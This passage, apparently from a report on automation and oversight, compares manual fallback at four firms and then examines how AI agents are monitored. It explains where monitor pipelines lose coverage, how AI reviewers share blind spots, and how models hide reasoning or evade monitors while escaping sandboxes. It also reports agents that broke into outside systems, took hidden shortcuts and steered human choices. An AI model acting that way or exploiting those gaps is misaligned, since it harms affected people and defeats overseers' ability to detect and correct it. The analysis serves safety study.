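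Hindsight makes the right action look more obvious than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out think the outcome was more predictable than people who don't know. Knowing about Power Peg makes Knight's 97 e-mails look like a clear warning. Whether staff should have noticed them depends partly on how many similar but harmless messages they received on other mornings, a number the SEC's order doesn't include.

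Investigators also have incomplete data and sometimes interests of their own. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators confirms event was caused by multiple factors* (2026), the engineer Miguel de Simón Martín points out that the panel couldn't obtain records of some generator disconnections because the owners didn't keep them. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists staff of Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator among its experts, although people from two unaffected grid operators led the work. The order against Knight was a negotiated settlement with the agency that wrote the rule the firm broke.

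An investigation's account of what happened is usually more reliable than its account of what would have prevented it. The European panel simulated some of its proposed remedies and found that one of them, adding more inertia (heavy rotating machinery that slows changes in the grid's frequency), would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. In the Knight case, the SEC could only reason that a second technician might have spotted the missed server. That is plausible, but a second technician who checks hundreds of correct installations may stop looking closely, as the students did when their aid was usually reliable.

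## When people had to take manual control back

Most emergencies in accident reports last minutes or hours. A firm that loses its automation for days or weeks learns whether its staff can still do the work themselves. Cyberattacks disabled the computers at two of the four firms described here. At the other two, the software kept running, but a storm or a power cut created more problems than the software could solve without people.

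### Norsk Hydro, 2019

Hackers attacked the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in the early hours of 19 March 2019. The attack affected the whole company, but some divisions coped much better than others. According to Hydro's summary, the divisions for energy, raw materials, primary metal and rolled products kept production close to normal, although this took a lot of manual work. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the smelters in Norway ran partly by hand to keep the attack from reaching them.

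Extruded Solutions, the division that makes aluminium components for carmakers and builders, was hit hardest. In the first days it ran at about half its normal capacity, and Hydro drew on stock to keep delivering. AlCircle's *Hydro's Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity* reported that after a week three of its four units were back at 70–80%, but the fourth, Building Systems, had almost stopped. Two days later Hydro put the three units at 80–85% and Building Systems at 40–50%. Progress then slowed. Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019), published five weeks after the attack, reported that the division was still at about 85% and relying on workarounds.

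The type of product probably explains much of the difference between divisions. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so a crew that can run the equipment can work for a while without new instructions. An extrusion plant makes different parts for different customers, so its staff need to know what each customer has ordered.

Hydro's summary doesn't say whether staff worked from printed instructions or relied on colleagues who remembered older methods. Other firms would need to know this to prepare. Printed instructions can last for decades if someone updates them, but experienced staff retire, and the experiments on skill suggest they may lose abilities they don't use.

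Hydro estimated the total cost at about 800 million kroner. It lost 300–350 million of that (about $40 million) in the first week, before the workarounds were running well.

### Asahi, 2025

At about 7 a.m. on 29 September 2025, systems at the Japanese brewer Asahi began to fail. Asahi Group Holdings' *Investigation Results and Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025) reports that an attacker had entered the network through equipment at one of the group's sites and released ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. Four hours after the failures began, the company disconnected the network and isolated its data centre.

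Asahi's factories were running again within about a week, but its order and shipping system was still down, so the company had trouble taking orders and delivering beer. Staff took orders in person, by telephone and by fax, according to The Star's *Japan cyberattack cripples Asahi operations, lifts rival brewers* (2025).

Just Drinks (2025) reported that beer sales in October were still more than 90% of their level a year earlier, but that they fell below 80% in November. The company attributed the drop partly to a surge of orders in October, when shipments resumed. Customers who had just refilled their shelves needed less the next month, which is a smaller version of the swings in the beer game. The average of the two months, roughly 85%, is therefore a better guide to what manual ordering could sustain than either month alone.

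Other products did worse. Best (2025) writes in *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack* that October soft-drink sales were about 60% of the previous year's. Food sales fell by more than a fifth, although Asahi gave priority to products such as infant formula and baby food (Best, 2025). That priority makes sense, but it means sales figures alone don't show how well the company served the customers who most needed its products.

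These comparisons with the previous year also include changes that had nothing to do with the attack. Claims Journal's *Asahi Sales Drop Worsens as Cyber Hack Disruption Lingers* (2025) reports that among Asahi's rivals in November, Kirin's beer sales rose by 1%, while Sapporo's sales volume fell by 12%. Part of Asahi's drop may therefore reflect a weak month for some brewers.

Asahi spent about two months containing the attack, restoring systems and improving security. It planned to bring back electronic ordering gradually from early December and expected near-normal logistics only by February 2026, according to inside.beer's *Japan* (2025). The company moved cautiously to avoid infecting its business partners. Its emergency manual system therefore had to last about four months.

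### Southwest Airlines, 2022

A winter storm disrupted most American airlines in the days before Christmas 2022, but Southwest kept cancelling flights in large numbers after the others had recovered. *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023), the US Senate testimony of Southwest's chief operating officer, describes how the weather disruption led to a scheduling problem.

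Southwest's crews usually work three-day assignments, flying from one city to the next. The storm stopped nearly all the airline's flights at Denver and then at Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its crews were based. When a crew couldn't start its assignment, its later flights had no crew either. If a crew was due to make four flights a day, one missed start could affect twelve flights.

Schedulers normally used software to find replacement crews. Watterson stressed that the software never stopped working. But cancellations came so quickly that staff couldn't keep the record of crew assignments up to date. Without a current record, schedulers didn't know the state of their own network, and the software couldn't reassign anyone. Staff fell back on slower manual methods, so more flights lost their crews and the backlog grew.

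On 26 December, managers decided to cancel about two-thirds of the flights planned for the next three days. This left about 1,500 departures a day, compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000 (Southwest Airlines, 2023). With fewer flights to staff, the airline could move aircraft and crews where it needed them, and it resumed a normal schedule on 30 December.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement Ahead of Southwest Hearing* gives 16,700 cancelled flights, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) gives 16,900. If Southwest would otherwise have flown its peak schedule, the three-day cut accounts for about 7,500 of these, or more than 40%. The cut cleared the backlog, and a similar cut made earlier might have prevented many of the other cancellations.

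The $140 million penalty was for how Southwest treated its customers, so it isn't an official finding about the scheduling software. The department found that the call centre was at times so full that callers heard only a busy signal. The storm had overwhelmed the staff who helped passengers as well as those who scheduled crews.

### Waymo, 2025

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker can't drive the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff answer questions from the cars, which may use or reject the advice.

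On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars coped for several hours, but at about 5 p.m. their requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, and cars waited at junctions for an answer. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they couldn't proceed without help. The count includes some ordinary traffic delays as well as stops at dark traffic lights.

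Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but this didn't clear the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

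Stopping is usually safe for a single car that is unsure what to do, but hundreds of stopped cars are not safe for a city. Similarly, the Spanish power plants protected themselves by disconnecting, which left the grid worse off. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed out that some of the stalled cars were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. A system in which each car requests help separately isn't well suited to that.

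The confirmation rule was a safeguard that kept a person in the loop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) dates the rule to the company's early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. It also reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day. The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

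### One cause, many requests

Staff who cope easily on ordinary days can be overwhelmed when requests arrive all at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles, and each needs one two-minute check a day, for a total of about 33 hours of work. Spread evenly over 24 hours, the checks keep an average of 1.4 people busy. If a power cut triggers every vehicle's check at the same moment, all 33 hours of work are due at once.

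| Staff on duty | Share of their time that checks take on an ordinary day | Time until the last vehicle has its answer if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 20 | 7% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100 | 1.4% | 20 minutes |

A manager who looked only at ordinary days would think 20 people were far too many. Planning from averages misses the problem, as it does with alarm floods, because it assumes that requests are independent.

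A real blackout is harder still, because a car that gets help soon reaches another dark traffic light. Suppose each of the 1,000 cars needs help again after ten minutes of driving, and 20 people can answer ten requests a minute. The queue grows until only 100 cars are driving, because 100 cars produce ten requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. Another 20 cars are getting help, and the other 880 wait an average of 88 minutes each.

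The company would need at least 167 people on duty to eliminate the wait by hiring. If the cars needed to ask only a twentieth as often, ten people could handle the requests. Waymo has taken the second approach and can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there need to ask less often. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. If all 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout had requested help at once, and 70 assistants had been free to spend two minutes on each, the last car would have waited about 24 minutes. The wait could have been longer because the assistants also served other cities. With human drivers, each car would have had its own person to make those decisions. Automation let Waymo employ far fewer people, which saves money but creates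 a bottleneck on the few days when all the cars need a person.

More generally, a backlog grows whenever

requests per minute × minutes per request > number of staff

A blackout or a storm increases the first number. A cyberattack increases the second, because staff do each task without their usual tools. Suppose an order takes a clerk 30 seconds on a computer and ten minutes by fax. Handling the same orders by fax in the same time would take 20 times as many clerks. The formula applies to any work that people must check or approve, including the output of AI systems.

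### How the four firms recovered

| Firm | What failed | Output that remained | Time to recover | How the firm reduced the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro | Computers across the company | Near normal in most divisions, about half in extrusion at first | Extrusion still at about 85% after five weeks | Restarted plants in stages and used stock |
| Asahi | Orders and shipping in Japan | About 85% of beer sales, 60% of soft-drink sales in October | About four months expected | Shipped fewer products, essential ones first |
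| Southwest | Up-to-date crew records | About a third of flights during the reset | Four days after deciding to cut flights | Cancelled flights in advance |
| Waymo | Prompt answers from remote staff | None while service was suspended | The next day in most areas | Stopped taking passengers |

The output figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the firms. The recovery times are easier to compare. Southwest and Waymo still had software they could trust, and recovered soon after they cut the number of tasks. The cyberattack victims first had to make sure their computers were clean, and worked by hand in the meantime.

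None of the four had enough people to do all the usual work manually. They regained control by doing less of it, so it mattered a great deal how soon they decided to cut back. Southwest waited five days after the storm began. Waymo took almost an hour after the surge in requests, partly because it wanted passengers to finish their trips, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026.

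Both companies had also received warnings. Southwest's unions had asked for better scheduling technology long before the storm, according to NY1 (2023). In June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. A queue that is only slow on a bad day can become unmanageable on a slightly worse one, which makes problems of that size easy to underestimate.

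### What the companies disclosed

Four cases are too few to show how often manual fallback works. Like accident files, they leave out the firms that coped without trouble, and firms that coped very badly have reasons to say little. Most of the figures also come from the companies themselves.

Waymo at first wouldn't say how many cars had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a regulatory conference in January, Waymo's representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Three weeks later, the company published the count of 1,593 stops. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), then reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The number of cars can't exceed 829, because many stopped more than once.

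Waymo also reported that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. A car that blocked a junction for an hour would count the same in that figure as one that waited three minutes. The city asked how long the cars had obstructed traffic, but Waymo declined to answer, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). The city's own records are incomplete because its staff were busy with the emergency and didn't report every stalled car.

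### Manual fallback as a measure of control

Manual fallback is the share of normal work that staff could do without the automation, and how long they could keep it up. Ordinary operating data don't show this. It depends on whether staff know how to do the work by hand and whether there are enough of them, and a company can be much stronger in one than the other. Hydro's smelter crews could evidently run their equipment with less automation. Asahi's staff knew how to take an order by telephone, but there weren't enough of them to take all the orders that way. Practice helps when staff lack the skill, but does little when there are too few of them.

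Before an emergency, a firm can estimate whether it has enough staff to do the essential work by hand by timing how long each task takes. It can also identify single events that would make many units need help at once, such as a power cut, a storm or a faulty update. It can decide in advance which work to drop first and who has the authority to drop it. Southwest has since set clearer criteria for escalating a disruption and trained a group of employees to help schedulers during extreme weather.

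Drills would test these estimates. San Francisco has asked state regulators to make driverless-car companies write emergency plans suited to their fleet size and test them with public agencies. A California law also gave these companies until July 2026 to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. If one event makes many cars stall, a company can meet that limit only if it has many spare staff or gets far fewer calls.

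More automation can reduce the number of calls, but each fix covers a particular cause, so a message about dark traffic lights doesn't help a car in a flooded street. Having fewer cars on the road helps whatever the cause. Before heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet, according to the incident registry The Machine Record (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026), and the company paused its service again.

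## How AI oversight is being automated now

For one evening in December 2025, Waymo's remote staff had more requests than they could answer. The people who oversee AI agents at the companies that build the most capable AI models are in that position every day. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. These companies now use agents for most of their programming and a growing share of their research, including some alignment research. They also use AI models to watch the agents, because agents sometimes do things nobody asked for. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

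### The oversight loop

Oversight of these agents is a feedback loop with five steps.

1. Agents work, and software records each session in a transcript, which contains the agent's actions and usually the reasoning it wrote down along the way.
2. An AI monitor, meaning an AI model that reads the work of other AI systems, flags whatever looks harmful or wrong.
3. Other programs and AI models filter and summarise the flags.
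4. People read a few of the flagged transcripts.
5. If something is wrong, someone stops the run, limits what the agents can do or changes how the company trains them.

According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, it is typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, so the monitor is often as advanced as the agent. The monitor takes the place of the sensor on the water tank, but it has to judge whether the agent did what its user wanted rather than measure a physical quantity. It can therefore be wrong even when nothing in it is broken.

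Some safeguards take effect before any person is involved. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can trigger either an automated safeguard or a human review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes offline monitoring, which checks transcripts after the agent has acted, from measures that prevent an action. These measures include sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach, and classifiers that block certain actions.

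People mostly review an AI's actions after they happen. Anthropic reports that its staff almost always review a transcript within a week of the work (quoted in Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). A reviewer who reads the transcript days later can improve the monitor or the next model, but can't prevent the actions it records.

### One transcript in a million

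Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and their monitors, collected figures that AI companies had published about their own oversight. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Offline monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those.

Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but if 100,000 flags are one to two in every thousand transcripts, the total is between 50 million and 100 million a week.

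| Step | Transcripts a week | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce | 50–100 million | 100% |
| AI monitors flag | About 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| People read | About 50 | 0.00005–0.0001% |

People therefore read about one transcript in a million, or perhaps one in two million. The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 OpenAI report that the company escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' coding sessions for review. This is at least ten times Anthropic's rate, but the companies count different things, and people may not have closely read every session that OpenAI escalated. By itself, a low rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave, that the monitor raises few false alarms, or that it misses a lot of misbehavior.

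The choice of which 50 transcripts people read matters more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged in a week show something seriously wrong. A reviewer who picked 50 at random each week would find one of them about once every two years. Finding these cases therefore depends almost entirely on the AI models that filter and summarise the flags, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively tested this step or the human review.

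Misses also compound across the steps. Suppose the monitor covers 90% of the agents' work and flags 90% of the serious problems in it. The filter passes on 80% of those, and the reviewer recognises 90% of the ones that arrive. The loop as a whole then catches only 58% of serious problems, even though no single step misses more than 20%.

Coverage is the easiest of these steps to overlook, because unmonitored work produces no flags. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports an estimate that only 75–94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring. Thezvi's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's risk report includes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions an eleven-month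 gap in one of the company's classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but when a monitor stops covering part of the work, the missing flags look the same as an absence of problems.

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing AI monitors and human reviewers together by planting known faults in the agents' work and counting how many get past both. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Outside researchers have already tested some AI monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers behind them. They add that such tests probably overstate real performance, because both people and AI models behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

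### The case for automated monitoring

No human staff could read this volume. If each transcript took five minutes to review, Anthropic would need between 100,000 and 210,000 reviewers working 40 hours a week to read all of its transcripts. In a single project, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on a famous problem about fluid flow and generated 130 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all.

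An AI monitor can read all of a system's output, and its attention doesn't fade as a person's does. It also lets a company run searches it could not otherwise attempt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic then discovered that the search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

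The company responded by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude, its AI model, then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, which would have taken a person nearly 400 working years at five minutes each. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding four known incidents is a limited test, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The first search also failed because it left out some transcripts, which a better reader would not have fixed. But without automation, Anthropic could realistically have checked only a small sample, which would almost certainly have missed all four. At this scale, AI monitors clearly help people know what their agents are doing.

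The argument depends on a fixed scale, but companies decide how many agents to run, just as Waymo decides how many cars to put on the road before a storm. They also decide how many reviewers to employ, so the limit of 50 transcripts a week is partly a choice. At five minutes per transcript, about 210 people could read every transcript that Anthropic's monitors flag. At half an hour, it would take about 1,250. The work would be dull, and most of the flags would probably be false alarms, so the reviewers' attention might suffer.

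Having few reviewers also leaves little spare capacity. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, reviewing them all would take 100 weeks. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but to finish within a day or two they would have to work hundreds of times faster.

### Approving by habit

People also oversee agents directly by approving requests the agents make while working, but this is slow. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic found its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. This delay gives staff a reason to approve requests quickly and companies a reason to stop requiring approval.

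Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents makes people less able to oversee them. In their account, users want the task finished but must also judge whether each step is safe. Because agents ask for approval repeatedly and most requests are harmless, users develop what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue and stop paying close attention. Those who do try to follow the work face a long, fast-moving record of plans, tool calls and results, spread over several components.

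Users then fall back on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Over time, users also get out of practice at the work. Companies often train new models on people's feedback, and if that feedback includes approvals given without thought, the training can reinforce behaviour that careful reviewers would have rejected.

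Most of these steps follow Bainbridge's 1983 argument, and the experiments with operators support several of them. The evidence about AI agents is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper relies partly on developers' own accounts and on studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. None of those studies followed people overseeing agents for years to see whether their oversight got worse. The step about training is the most speculative, but it would also be the most serious, because one person's inattention would affect a model that many people use.

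Senior staff at AI companies still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, but AI agents increasingly prepare the material those staff use to decide. In an experiment, Anthropic researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with the agents chose that option 86% of the time, according to Pistillo and colleagues. People would have chosen some of those options anyway, so the figure alone is not a measure of the agents' influence. The result is still a reason for caution about treating a person's approval as an independent decision.

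Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important steps, displays that help users catch up with what the agent has done, and rotating staff before they tire. These measures would probably help, but every pause adds to the waiting companies are trying to eliminate. A company could limit the waiting by asking for approval far less often, and only where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

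### Code review in open-source projects

Companies keep most of their internal reviews private, but open-source projects publish theirs. To change one of these projects, a programmer submits a pull request, which other people can comment on before it is accepted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses these records to measure how much attention people give new code. It also proposes a way to test whether staff understand the work they approve.

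The data come from AI projects at 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. The study compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and the typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code than in early 2024.

| Measure | Early 2024 | Late 2025 to mid-2026 |
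|---|---|---|
| Pull requests without detected AI use that a person reviewed | About 80% | About 80% |
| Pull requests with detected AI use that a person reviewed | – | Typically 8 percentage points lower |
| Pull requests from high-volume automated accounts that a person reviewed | About 50% | Below 30% at the lowest |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no detected AI use | 100 (index) | 46 by June 2026 |
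| Comments per 1,000 lines, detected AI use | 100 (index) | 36 by June 2026 |

People still reviewed most changes, but they wrote far fewer comments per line of code. When Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight, the gap between pull requests with and without AI disappeared, so a few very active contributors seem to account for it. There were only 42 high-volume accounts. In projects that were active throughout, the share of these accounts' pull requests that people reviewed fell from 50% to about 40%, a smaller fall than across all projects.

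If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and reviewers write 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments per contributor rises by about 30%. This rough calculation suggests that reviewers as a group were doing slightly more work, spread over almost three times as much code.

Comments measure attention only indirectly. AI-written code may contain more routine lines that need no comment, and an AI reviewer may have removed the obvious mistakes before a person looked. Open-source projects may also differ from a company's private code. But statements from inside the companies are consistent with the data. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

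### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

The obvious way to relieve that bottleneck is to have another AI model review the code. This helps less if both reviewers miss the same faults, just as a second safeguard adds less protection if it shares a sensor with the first.

Suppose each reviewer misses a share p of all faults, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is

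p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second reviewer then catches 45% of the faults the first one missed, compared with 90% if their misses were independent.

| Reviewers | Faults that get past all of them |
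|---|---|
| One reviewer that misses 10% | 10% |
| Two such reviewers, independent | 1% |
| Two such reviewers, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Two such reviewers, correlation 0.9 | 9.1% |
| One that misses 10% and one that misses 20%, independent | 2% |

The last row matters most in practice because it shows that adding a weaker reviewer that misses different faults helps more than adding a second copy of the better one. Adding more copies doesn't solve the problem. If the correlation of 0.5 arises because all the reviewers get the same result on half the faults and independent results on the rest, even a hundred of them would miss 5% of faults.

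A correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but AI reviewers are likely to make correlated errors. Two models from one company usually share training data and methods, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Pistillo and colleagues list blind spots shared by monitors and agents among the widely acknowledged risks. In Anthropic's risk report, Claude reviews the assessment of its own risks. Such a review may catch errors in the argument, but it isn't independent evidence about Claude.

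The calculation also assumes that reviewers work equally hard whether or not someone else is checking. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues tested AI agents on software and consulting tasks and found that teams can act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

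If this happened to the two reviewers above, so that each missed 20% of faults, 12% of faults would get past both at a correlation of 0.5, and the pair would be worse than one careful reviewer. In the experiments, naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Letting the agents talk in a group or criticise one another didn't reliably help. A company can easily copy the safety lead by making one reviewer answerable for each decision.

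### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. This record, called a chain of thought, gives AI monitors a source of information that no plant operator had. An agent that plans to cheat on a test, for example, may write that plan down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended using the record to detect misbehaviour, but warned that it is imperfect and that changes in how companies build models could make it less useful.

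One such change occurred at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied, by mistake, to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall does not prove that the model took fewer shortcuts.

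The penalty had changed the written reasoning as well as the behaviour, so a monitor that relied on that reasoning would have reported a large improvement while becoming less able to detect the remaining shortcuts. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Anthropic has had a related problem, as thezvi notes. Its August risk report covers training that exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure.

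Companies can avoid this mistake, but the written record is also becoming less useful for reasons that are harder to avoid. In December 2026 AISI published the results of tests it runs on new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

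When a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor has less to read. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings.

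Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In a third test, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Recent models avoided detection more often than earlier ones in the weakest sandbox, but the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex steps.

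These tests measure what models can do when instructed. AISI had no figures on how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain why. The basic aim of early training is to predict text, and models that do this better are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Some later training makes them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

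If so, ordinary progress makes the loop's best sensor worse while the agents it monitors become more capable. A monitor can still check an agent's actions against records that don't depend on what the agent writes about itself, such as network traffic and file changes. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked a separate measurement of this kind.

### An outside review of Anthropic's case

In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in October.

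Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk as of July 2026 was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave less weight than Anthropic did to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

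The review rated the risk low mainly because current models have limited capabilities, so the rating is little evidence that existing safeguards would work on stronger models. The protection from limited capability is temporary. As models get stronger, monitoring and training have to improve just to keep the risk from rising.

METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal report and didn't inspect the monitoring itself. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions, and its comments led only to small changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Anthropic is unlikely to have pushed METR towards such criticism, so the veto is more reason to doubt the reassuring part of the review than the critical part.

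### Stopping a run

When the loop finds something wrong, someone has to be able to stop the agents. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

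Thirty-five seconds is fast for people, but in that time 10,000 agents working at the average rate of the project on fluid flow would write about 14 million tokens. The wait before the order is likely to be much longer. Pistillo and colleagues describe an earlier incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

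| Stage in that incident | Time |
|---|---|
| From the behaviour to the flag | Up to 15 minutes |
| From the flag to the start of human review | 3 minutes |
| From the start of review to the stop | 2 hours 30 minutes |

Almost 90% of the delay came after a person had started looking. A faster monitor would have saved a few minutes at most, and a 35-second switch helps only after someone decides to use it. Knight Capital's staff could also disconnect their router but had no clear rule for when to do so. OpenAI could shorten the longest stage by letting the reviewer halt a run before investigating.

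Halting first makes more sense for AI research than for many industrial systems. A paused training run costs money, but it doesn't overheat or leave a city without power, so stopping most such work is safe. The exception is work in which an agent has already affected something outside the company. Stopping the model's output doesn't undo a change to someone else's computer, and it may not stop a program the agent left running there.

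AISI also paused its own highest-risk security evaluations in 2026, after agents in one security evaluation went beyond their task and took action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), restarting them required tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. It resumed most of the work around the beginning of October. Setting the conditions in advance gave staff something to check before restarting, when they had good reason to want the work to continue.

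## Experiments in automating alignment research

AI companies also use agents to do some alignment research. The agent works in a feedback loop, trying a method, measuring the result and trying again. The sensor in this loop is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People keep control of the research only to the extent that the score measures what they want.

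### Ten failures and 1,601 attempts

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described a test of this loop at Anthropic. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models through post-training, which is further training that adjusts how a model behaves. For each kind of failure, the loop worked as follows.

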